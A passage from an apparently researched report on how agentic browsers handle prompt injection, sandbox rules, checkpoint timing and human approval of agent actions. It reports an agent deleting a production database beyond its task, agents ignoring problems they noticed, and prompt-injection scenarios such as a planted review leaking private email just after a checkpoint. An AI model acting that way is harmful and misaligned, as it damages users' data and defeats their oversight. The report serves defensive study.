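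Trail of Bits' quickest remedy is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser with none of the user's data. The firm concedes that this removes much of the convenience that makes these products attractive. Users could sign in again whenever a task required it, though this would add friction.

### Rules about sites and data

A list of allowed sites is less drastic. It leaves the listed sites open and blocks all others, which rules out open-ended searching, where the user can't name the sites in advance.

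Parker describes a finer version for Chrome, in which software draws up two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Data from sites on the first list may go only to sites on the second. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, since an invented address could carry private data. As of December 2025, Google had implemented only the second list.

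On the hotel errand, both the mailbox and the travel site would probably be on that second list, because searching a mailbox usually takes clicking and typing. The rule would then allow the request in the planted review, because the email would move between two sites that both belong to the task.

*ceLLMate* (2025) proposes a sandbox that checks each request the browser sends, not just which site it goes to. A rule could let the agent search a mailbox but stop it from sending anything. Writing the rules is the hard part, because a user thinks of "sending an email", while the browser handles a web address and a set of parameters. The proposal depends on a map of each website's requests, which its authors hope will become a public standard.

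Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. An agent that has read nothing may send requests anywhere. After it reads one site, it may contact only that site, and after reading two it may contact none, because nobody can tell which site influenced it. Trail of Bits calls this approach flexible, but it would stop the hotel errand when the agent tried to go from the listings to the mailbox. The errand would work only on a single travel site, with the loyalty number supplied in the request.

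SOPGuard, which Wang, Chen and colleagues built for BrowserOS, labels each piece of data with the site it came from. Anything the model writes inherits the labels of the data used to produce it. When the agent is about to type something into a page from a different site, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user instead of refusing. In tests, this reduced unauthorised transfers to zero. The agent completed about as many tasks as before and took 2 to 6% longer.

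That zero doesn't include bad transfers that users approve, since any transfer the user approves counts as authorised. On the hotel errand, she would expect to be asked about moving her loyalty number from the mailbox to the travel site. If the planted review had made the agent move the whole email, she would be asked at the same moment about the same two sites. She could tell the difference only if the prompt showed her the text being moved.

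Rules about sites also can't prevent a leak when the planted text and the private data are on the same site. A mailbox, for example, contains strangers' messages as well as the user's own. Trail of Bits demonstrated a leak of this kind on Instagram.

### Counting the interruptions that rules save

Many of these rules lead to a question for the user when they block something, so it makes sense to judge them partly by how many questions they leave. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, propose crediting the rules for each approval they make unnecessary. They think researchers have understated the benefits of enforced data-flow rules. Earlier studies found that such rules cut task completion by up to 30% on one benchmark, but those studies gave the protected agent no human help and compared it with an unprotected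 agent whose risky actions all went through. In a real product, a person would have had to approve those actions.

The mechanism, information-flow control, gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. The model's output takes the most restrictive labels of its inputs, so a summary based on the user's request and a stranger's web page is untrusted. Ordinary software checks the labels before each consequential action. The action may go ahead if only trusted data influenced the decision to take it. Some actions that send data out may also go ahead if every recipient is allowed to read the data. Anything else needs a person's approval.

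Used alone, this would soon halt an agent, because reading a single web page makes everything it does afterwards untrusted. FIDES, an earlier system by several of the same authors, therefore hides untrusted text in a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name. It can pass the variable to a tool or have a second, quarantined model extract something from it. It can also read the text directly, but then its later actions count as untrusted.

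The new agent, Prudentia, has the rules in its instructions and plans around them. Before opening a variable, it must state why and what it will do next. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which then counts as trusted. If an email contains ten to-do items, endorsing the email interrupts the user once, instead of ten times to approve each resulting action.

Kolluri and colleagues measure human load in two ways:

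- **HITL load** (for "human in the loop") is the number of actions that fail the check, added up over all the tasks the agent completes.
- **TCR@*k*** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* failed checks.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, fails one, and completes the others with 0, 0 and 5 failed checks. Its HITL load is 5, its TCR@0 is 50%, and its completion rate with unlimited approvals is 75%.

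The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The researchers measured human-in-the-loop (HITL) load without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every failed check on a task that the agent went on to complete. Each cell in the table shows the completion rate with unlimited approvals, then the HITL load, both averaged over five runs.

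| Model | Asks before every consequential action | Same agent with data-flow rules | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2%, 59.4 | 72.2%, 39.4 | 56.3%, 7.8 | 61.4%, 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 62.5%, 48.2 | 62.5%, 32.4 | 64.3%, 18.8 | 69.8%, 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 70.1%, 48.6 | 70.1%, 34.6 | 75.7%, 36.8 | 73.2%, 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3%, 52.0 | 72.3%, 40.4 | 78.9%, 41.3 | 80.0%, 7.3 |

The comparison between the first two agents is the cleanest because only the rules differ. The rules removed between 22% and 34% of the interruptions without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia did much better with the strongest model, GPT-5, completing 72.7% of tasks without any human help, compared with 35.1% for the agent that always asks.

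Kolluri and colleagues also claim that Prudentia consistently needs less human help than every alternative, but in their own GPT-4o results it interrupted three times as often as FIDES. That comparison unfairly favors FIDES, though, because the measure of human help counts only completed tasks, and FIDES completed fewer of them. With GPT-4o, Prudentia also cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the simple agent with rules, although that was still under seven cents, and the researchers hadn't tried to reduce it.

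The researchers ran a second test on browser tasks using WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Prudentia needed no approvals, while the agent that always asks averaged between 1 and 3.7 per task. No planted instruction diverted Prudentia, and it completed at least as many tasks with every model. But the tasks were upvoting a post and leaving a comment, which an agent can do without reading what strangers wrote. The researchers could also label which parts of each page came from users, and real websites don't have such labels.

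The hotel errand is harder because the agent has to read the listings to choose between them. Under the rules used for WASP, every click and keystroke after the agent read them would fail the check, unless the user endorsed the listings. If she endorsed a page containing the planted review, the review would count as trusted too, and that one answer would remove the protection.

With this method, untrusted text cannot cause a consequential action without a person's approval, whatever its wording, if the labels and rules are right. No test of a model can guarantee this. The rules limit which actions are possible, but a permitted action can still be a bad idea. If the model misreads the dates in the user's request, a booking for the wrong weekend passes every check. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their rules can replace human approval only for security, not for catching the model's mistakes.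 They also assume that the person catches any attack that reaches her, and they leave the design of the approval prompts to future work.

Someone also has to set a sandbox's limits sensibly. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang, Li and Tian attribute this to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. In their survey of 21 agent systems, 16 let users limit scope, but none offered trust labels on data.

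### The 84% figure

Simpler sandboxes are in everyday use. In *Beyond permission prompts* (20 October 2025), Anthropic reports that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in its internal use of Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users, the period or any count of incidents, so readers can't check whether the reduction was safe.

Until then, Claude Code had asked for permission before most commands and every change to a file. In the sandbox, commands can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers, and the operating system enforces both limits. Claude runs commands within those limits without asking and prompts the user when it needs something outside them. Anthropic explains that each limit depends on the other, because a compromised agent could send out secret keys if network access were open and could break out of the sandbox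 if file access were open.

A browser probably can't match that reduction. Editing files and running tests happen mostly on one machine, while almost everything a browser agent does involves a remote site. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, and adds that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Developers can also review and reverse changes to project files through version control, but there is no version control for a sent email.

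Claude Code also had more unnecessary questions to cut, because it used to ask about many harmless commands. Browser agents already ask mainly about new sites and consequential actions. If the user approves the travel site in advance, she avoids one question, about whether the agent may open it. The agent still has to ask about paying for the room, because the payment happens on the site she approved.

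## When to ask: a model of timing and the experiment that tested it

Limits on sites and data reduce the number of questions an agent has to ask its user, but the timing of the remaining questions still matters. Prompting the user at every click takes more of her attention than the errand is worth. If the agent checks with her only at the end, she may find that it spent ten minutes comparing hotels for the wrong weekend. Researchers have treated the choice of when to ask as a calculation, at first for one decision and more recently for a whole task.

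### The rule for a single decision

LookOut, a Microsoft research project from the late 1990s, scanned a user's email for meetings to put in her calendar. It estimated the probability that each message called for a meeting, then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gives the rule for choosing among the three, which is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and take the option with the highest total. Under this rule, an agent that is about to act should interrupt the user when the expected loss from acting without asking is greater than the loss from the interruption.

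Suppose the hotel agent has reached the booking button for a non-refundable room that costs $200 in total. Let *q* be the probability that this is the booking the user wants. With invented costs, the options compare like this:

| Option | Loss if she wants this booking | Loss if she doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | $0 | $200 | (1 − *q*) × $200 |
| Ask first | $2 of her time | $2 of her time | $2 |
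| Stop and do nothing | $20 of her time, to book it herself | $0 | *q* × $20 |

If *q* is 95%, the expected loss is $10 for booking without asking, $2 for asking and $19 for stopping, so the agent should ask. Booking without asking has the lowest expected loss only when *q* is above 99%, and stopping only when *q* is below 10%. If the room came with free cancellation and a mistaken booking cost her just $10 of trouble, the upper threshold would fall to 80%.

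Horvitz's thresholds also change with circumstances. An unwanted action is worse when the user is focused on something else, so the software should be more certain before it acts. LookOut delayed its offers after the user opened a long message, because people wanted time to read it. An agentic browser could save a minor question until the user comes back to the tab, although waiting to ask before making a booking may mean losing the room.

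The flat $2 for asking is a simplification. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher effort score to questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human annotators agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. In tests with simulated customers, limiting agents to one to three optional questions cut the total effort score by 36 to 73%. The agents kept 86 to 94% of the task reward they earned when they could ask freely.

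*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to the choice of question. Its agent simulates the possible answers, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking. By this measure, a question is worthless if every answer would lead to the same booking, however unsure the agent is about the user's tastes. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. But when Zhang and colleagues tested an adapted version in customer service, it took slightly more of users' attention than an agent with no limit. The original method also relies on the language model's probability estimates, so it can't help when the model is overconfident.

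A rule applied to one decision at a time can also miss how mistakes build up. If the agent clicks the wrong date in a hotel's calendar, the user could easily fix it right away, so the agent wouldn't ask under a rule that counts only the effort of that fix. But if the mistake is still there twenty steps later, the work done since then is wrong too.

### How people check an agent's work

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model for whole sequences of steps after watching how eight people dealt with agents' mistakes. Each person did five tasks with existing agents, including booking a hotel in New York and filling a grocery cart. The participants checked every step of the first task and checked the other four only at the end.

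Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One said the results were so far from what they had intended that the run was a waste of time. Checking every step didn't appeal either, and another participant said they would "rather do it myself". Six said that even though they could take over at any moment, they were still unsure when to look. Oversight by watching has this weakness because it leaves the timing entirely to the user.

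Participants mostly followed the same sequence of confirmation, diagnosis and correction. They first checked whether the final screen matched what they expected. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent and waited while it redid everything from that step onwards. All 40 runs reached confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction. In two runs, participants preferred to download the finished file and fix it themselves.

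Some of the agents' errors could easily happen on the hotel errand. In a travel task, the agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who read only the list would have approved the wrong dates.

### The formula

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing into a formula for the expected time to finish a task correctly. A checkpoint is a point where the agent pauses and the user confirms its work so far. The formula needs these quantities:

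- *n*, the number of steps in the task
- *p*, the probability that the agent gets a step right if all the earlier ones were right
- *c*, the time the user takes to confirm at a checkpoint
- *d*, the time she takes to inspect one step during diagnosis
- *f*, the time she takes to tell the agent how to fix a mistake
- *r*, the time the agent takes to redo one step

The model lets all of these except *n* differ from step to step, but the formula is easier to read if they are constant. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end is

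*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* to the end if all later checkpoints are in the best places. The Σ adds up the cases in which the first error occurs at step *i* + 1, *i* + 2, and so on up to *j*.

The user spends time *c* at the checkpoint whether or not the agent made an error. If it made no error, only the rest of the task remains. If the first error was at step *m*, she inspects each step from *i* + 1 to *m*, explains the fix, and waits while the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The last step she can rely on is then *m* − 1, and the calculation continues from there. The calculation leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps because it takes equally long under every schedule.

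An algorithm then places the checkpoints by working backwards from the end, where there is always one. With two steps left, it compares placing the next checkpoint after one step with placing it after both, and keeps the quicker option. It repeats this with three steps left, reusing its earlier results, and continues back to the start.

For example, suppose each step is 90% reliable, and it takes 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. These values are close to those Zhou and colleagues use for image editing. The example leaves out the time to explain a fix, as their algorithm does, because the user has to explain each mistake under any schedule. The last two steps then take an expected 16.5 seconds with one check at the end and 25.1 seconds with a check after each, so the algorithm skips the check in between. If redoing a step took 100 seconds, two checks would be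 slightly faster, at 45.1 seconds against 46.5.

The best checkpoint schedule depends heavily on how reliable the steps are. In a simulated 16-step task, it had a checkpoint after nearly every step when reliability was 70% or less, and only the final checkpoint when it was 99%. When Zhou and colleagues made four steps in the middle less reliable than the rest, the checkpoints clustered around those four.

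The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, that an error makes the steps after it wrong too, and that confirming one step confirms all the earlier ones. It also assumes that the user doesn't know the task well enough to go straight to the mistake. The first assumption fits hotel tasks less well. In two hotel runs, participants failed to identify an error, partly because a slightly more expensive room with better transport isn't clearly a mistake.

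### A simpler calculation

A rougher calculation, offered as an illustration and not as Zhou and colleagues' model, shows the same trade-off with less algebra. A task has *n* steps of *t* seconds each, and the user checks every *k* steps, taking *c* seconds each time. Suppose that checks catch every error and that the agent redoes the whole segment after a failed check. One attempt at a segment takes *kt* + *c* seconds and succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ, so a segment needs 1/*p*ᵏ attempts on average. With *n*/*k* segments, the expected time is

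(*n*/*k*) × (*kt* + *c*) / *p*ᵏ

For 20 steps of 10 seconds and checks of 15 seconds, this gives:

| When the user checks | Expected time if each step is 97% reliable | Expected time if each step is 99.5% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 515 seconds | 503 seconds |
| Every 5 steps | 303 seconds | 267 seconds |
| Every 10 steps | 312 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Only at the end | 395 seconds | 238 seconds |

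At 97%, checking every five steps is the quickest of these schedules, but checking every ten takes only nine seconds longer, so the exact spacing matters little. At 99.5%, checking only at the end is quickest, so better agents need fewer checks to work efficiently.

Both this calculation and Zhou and colleagues' model count a second of the agent's running time the same as a second of the user's attention. That suits a user who waits at the screen, but one who does other work in the meantime mostly cares about the time she spends checking. At 97% reliability, she spends 70 seconds checking if she checks every five steps and 28 seconds if she checks at the end. The gap would be smaller in practice, because a check that covers twenty steps takes longer than one that covers five.

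Checks can also take far longer than 15 seconds. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) had twelve people judge, while thinking aloud, whether a browser agent had answered questions correctly. Each judgment took between six and a half and nearly nine minutes on average, depending on how the software summarised the agent's work. If each check in the illustration took six and a half minutes, the 97% agent would need about 34 minutes with checks every five steps and 18 with one check at the end.

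### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Real agents vary in speed and make different mistakes each time, so the researchers built a simulation with fixed timings and planted errors modelled on real ones, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item. There were three kinds of task, the third taken from the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each participant did each kind twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end, and also did one trial without an error. This within-subjects design compares each person's times under the two schedules.

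| Task | Steps | Reliability per step | Agent's time per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 17.44% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 7.46% |
| Playing *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 15.64% |

Overall, participants took 229 seconds per task with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with a check at the end. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred checking at the end, and two had no preference. The time saving was largest on the shopping task, which is the closest to an agentic browser's work.

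The effect of intermediate checks depended on when the error occurred. They saved about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had only the latest steps to consider.

The experiment compared intermediate checks with checking only at the end, and nobody checked every step. The preference for intermediate checks therefore doesn't show that people would prefer them to step-by-step approval, which some browsers offer. Zhou and colleagues made that comparison in a simulation, placing checkpoints at random with varying frequency and running each schedule 5,000 times. Schedules with very few or very many checkpoints were slow, and the model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one. But the simulation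 uses the model's assumptions, so it can't test them.

The 13.54% saving probably also overstates users' average gain. The statistical test covers 144 pairs of trials, three for each participant, and all contained an error. At the reliabilities in the table, about a third of real runs would finish without an error, and in those runs the extra checks only add time. Zhou and colleagues also took the reliabilities from runs of agents such as ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. With a more reliable agent, intermediate checks would save less time.

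The reported times seem to be partly calculated. Six trials at the overall average of 247 seconds would take almost 25 minutes, yet sessions lasted about 15. Participants probably didn't sit through all of the agent's running time, which made up 78% of the total. They might have felt differently about interruptions if they had waited, or if they had been in the middle of other work. Most participants (83%) agreed that intermediate checks help prevent harmful errors, but the experiment measured time, so this was only their impression.

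### Asking early

The large saving on early errors fits a separate experiment on the timing of questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a set point while the agent was working. They measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it halfway through raised it only to 44%. The benefit of supplying a missing input, such as which data source to use, declined more slowly. Agents that received an input nine-tenths of the way through did worse than agents that never received it (25% against 33%), possibly because the late correction disrupted earlier work.

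Gulati and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On coding tasks, agents that learned a missing rule nine-tenths of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it.

For the hotel errand, these results suggest that the agent should ask about the dates and price limit before it starts searching, but can wait until the booking form to ask for the loyalty number. Agents didn't time their questions this way on their own. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came around the middle of the task on average. Newer models may do better.

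A browser could also learn from its users when to ask. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent and trained models to predict when a person would step in. In a small user study, people rated an agent that used these predictions 36.8% more useful. But the training data show when people did step in, which may not be when they should have. If users overlooked a wrong date, the model would learn to predict no intervention there. The training data also exclude the group of users who rarely intervened.

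### Steps that can't be redone

In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the greatest harm an error can cause is the time lost finding it and redoing the work. But redoing the work can't recover the money for a non-refundable room or recall an email sent to a stranger. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of the system's estimated accuracy. Without such checkpoints, the most efficient schedule for a very reliable agent has only one check, after the last step, when the agent has already paid the hotel.

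Adding a large loss to the formula helps only if the probabilities are right. Suppose an agent is about to delete a mailbox permanently, the user would value the loss at $50,000, and a question costs $2. Under Horvitz's rule, the agent should act without asking only if it is more than 99.996% sure. Establishing that reliability would take tens of thousands of observed deletions, and a redesign of the mail site could make those observations out of date.

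The formula also assumes that checks catch every error. Suppose instead that the user in the example with 97% reliability overlooks 30% of the faulty segments she checks, and that nobody looks at them again. Then 17% of tasks end with an undetected error if she checks every step, 18% if she checks every five steps and 20% if she checks only at the end. More frequent checks barely help, and they would do harm if the extra prompts made her less attentive. Experiments are needed to measure how often people notice a dangerous action.

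The model also fails under attack, because it treats errors as accidents with a known probability at each step, while an attacker can choose the step. A planted review could get the agent to paste the loyalty email into the "special requests" box just after a checkpoint, and the travel site might have the text before the next one. Random timing wouldn't solve this, since checking before a random fifth of actions would miss 80% of single-action leaks.

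A good record can make this worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the reliability estimate as the agent succeeds or fails. Suppose a browser starts with an estimate of 90%, weights it as ten observed steps, and then records 90 correct steps, or about three hotel errands. The estimate rises to 99%, the level at which the 16-step schedule kept only its final check. But errands completed without an attack are almost no evidence of how the agent will handle one.

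Consequential actions therefore need a check immediately beforehand, however reliable the agent is on average. Zhang and colleagues similarly set budgets that limit optional questions but exempt mandatory confirmations. For the hotel errand, the browser could ask about dates and price at the start, then let the agent compare listings without interruption. It would ask again before the agent enters personal data into the form, showing the exact text, and before it clicks the booking button. As agents become more reliable, browsers can drop the checks that only save time, but the checks on personal data and booking would have to stay.

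## Do people catch a dangerous action when asked?

Asking the user to approve an action just before the agent pays or sends something helps only if the user notices that the action is wrong. In the largest experiment on this, people refused 14% of dangerous requests, while in the best condition of a much smaller one, they refused 76%. Neither experiment used an agentic browser, so the refusal rate to expect from browser users depends on which experiment's conditions are closer to theirs.

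### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic published the larger experiment in August 2026, when it announced that automatic review would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

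Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
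| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the reviewer caught alone. The testers did worst on the commands the reviewer missed, although one reason to keep a human check alongside software is that a person might catch what it misses. They refused about 5% of the commands the reviewer allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, perhaps because some of the allowed commands looked harmless to people too.

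The total of 943 holds only if testers would have behaved the same way with the reviewer switched on. If the reviewer handled the routine prompts, people would see fewer prompts and might read each one more carefully, or they might trust the reviewer and read less carefully. Anthropic doesn't report testing people and the reviewer together.

The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, which *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) traces to research on consent dialogs and browser security warnings. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt's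 2013 field study of browser warnings found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. Both studies observed people outside the laboratory, so habituation isn't limited to test subjects. The second also suggests that a better prompt could slow habituation.

Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Testers who click through prompts quickly will answer more of them, so those who had answered 50 may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, or how many testers had reached 50 prompts.

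Fatigue is not the main problem, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. If all testers had refused it at the early-session rate, about 179 would have caught it instead of 143. Asking for approval less often is worthwhile, but it can't by itself make a person recognise a dangerous command.

### How far the 13.6% carries over

Anthropic sells the reviewer that scored highest in this comparison, and its post doesn't list the commands used. If Anthropic chose them by its own definition of danger, it tested the reviewer on the kind of command it had built the reviewer to block. The post also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the reviewer in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

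The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and some may have approved a command because they correctly assumed it couldn't do real damage in a study environment. People working with their own files or mailbox would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than they would be at home because they knew they were being evaluated.

Shell commands are also harder to read than most browser prompts, so 13.6% is probably too low for a plain request such as "send this email to this address". But even a clear prompt, such as "Book this room for $230", doesn't remind the user of her $200 limit.

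The experiment closely resembles real browsing in that the testers met a single dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones while they were busy with something else. If browser users did no better, even a browser that flagged most dangerous actions would prevent few of them. For example, if it flagged 90% of dangerous actions and users approved 86% of those, about 87% of all dangerous actions would go ahead.

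### Four ways to present the same request

An approval protects the user only if the prompt accurately shows what will run, and even an accurate prompt can leave out what she needs to know. Suppose she tells an agent to send only summary totals to her auditor. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so she can't tell from the request alone that sending the file would break her rule.

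Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt for such cases and compared it with three simpler ones:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The action-grounded prompt added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The chronological log added the user's original instructions and every earlier step, in order of time.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger presented the same facts as the log in a different arrangement. It quoted the user's restriction at the top and listed the exact pending action. One sentence then connected that action to the earlier steps that mattered, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The user could open those steps to check.

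The ledger didn't say whether the action broke the rule, so the user still had to judge that herself.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each interface to 20 of them. Each person decided on 12 requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, documents or purchasing. Six of the 12 requests broke the user's rules. The table covers all 960 decisions, with the miss rate in the second column and the false alarm rate in the third.

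| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision | Self-rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Action-grounded prompt | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

People approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, 39 with the log, and 29 with the ledger. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which the log also did. The evidence that the ledger's arrangement helped further is weak. After adjusting for the kind of task and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points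 to an increase of 3.8. They are more confident that the ledger saved time, about five seconds per decision.

People also refused more legitimate requests as the prompts became more detailed, 17 of 120 with the ledger compared with 10 with the conventional prompt. That increase is much smaller than the 37 extra unsafe requests they refused, so the more detailed prompts seem to have improved their judgment and not just made them stricter.

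The ledger's larger drawback is effort. People took about twice as long to decide as with the conventional prompt, and they rated the work considerably more demanding. If a browser used the ledger for all 30 actions of the hotel errand, the user would spend almost 17 minutes reading prompts. Two such prompts, one before the agent enters personal data and one before it books, would take about a minute. The first could show that the agent is about to enter the whole loyalty email in the "special requests" box, and quote her request, which mentions only the number.

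### Why the two experiments differ so much

Even with the conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers had only 12 decisions to make and nothing else to do. Half of the requests were unsafe, so attentive volunteers would soon have learned to expect them. The requests also involved emails and documents instead of shell commands. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell how much each difference matters.

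A browser user reads the same kind of request as the volunteers, but her situation is more like the testers', because attacks are rare and she has handed over the task to do something else. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the dominant risk when violations are rare. False alarms would also matter more. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and users refuse requests at the ledger's rates. In 1,000 requests, they would refuse about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 140 legitimate ones, so about 19 out of 20 refusals would stop something harmless. Users who kept getting that result would probably start refusing less often.

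Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind the ledger without any people. It records what the agent actually does, traces which data went into each file, and can block an action that breaks the user's rules. With blocking off, two small open models carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. With blocking on, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When the researchers removed part of the record, the share of violations building up over several steps that the software detected fell from 86% to 64%. A browser's record would probably have gaps, because it can show that the agent clicked a button but not always what the website did next.

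### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

In another experiment, people watched a browser agent work, much as users did in OpenAI's Watch Mode. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built mock shopping, social media and video sites for 16 tasks. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Such designs are common on real websites and don't involve prompt injection.

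The researchers first ran six agents on their own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all run through a framework called Browser Use, each fell for six of the 16 designs. Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, fell for none, avoiding 11 and stopping to ask the user about the other five. The agents often avoided a design without recognising it, for instance by picking the first item with a reasonable price, so their success may not carry over to other sites. Recognising a problem didn't always help either, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item in its cart and went to the checkout anyway.

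Next, 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and oversaw Operator on the other eight. As overseers, they watched recordings that they could pause. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

| Manipulative design | Operator alone | People alone avoided it | People overseeing Operator avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | Stopped to ask | 33% | 80% |
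| Confusingly worded choice | Stopped to ask | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | Stopped to ask | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information made to look irrelevant | Stopped to ask | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | Stopped to ask | 40% | 25% |
| The other 11 designs, on average | Avoided all | 90% | 98% |

Tang and colleagues write that oversight made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. In another four, everyone avoided the manipulation with or without oversight, and in the other two the overseers did slightly worse.

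The 98% in the last row is weak evidence about human oversight, because Operator avoided those designs without help and the overseer mainly had to leave it alone. People's judgment mattered on the five designs where Operator stopped to ask, and there they avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% when they worked alone. Overseeing the agent helped, but they still failed to avoid the manipulation nearly half the time. Handing a decision back to users helps least when they would have fallen for the same trick themselves. For example, many participants accepted forced registration, and some considered it normal practice.

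People were more useful when the result clearly differed from what they wanted. Working alone, 70% noticed and corrected an extra item in the shopping cart, the kind of problem that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seen and ignored. On the hotel errand, booking two rooms instead of one would be a similar error.

### Where the overseers were looking

Most overseers switched between two panels, one showing the agent's plan in text and the other showing its actions on the page. Some relied on the plan alone. Eight people described switching back and forth and often missing actions because the screen changed too fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One wondered whether it had bought a product because it was the cheapest. People who are working out the agent's reasons have less attention left for checking the website.

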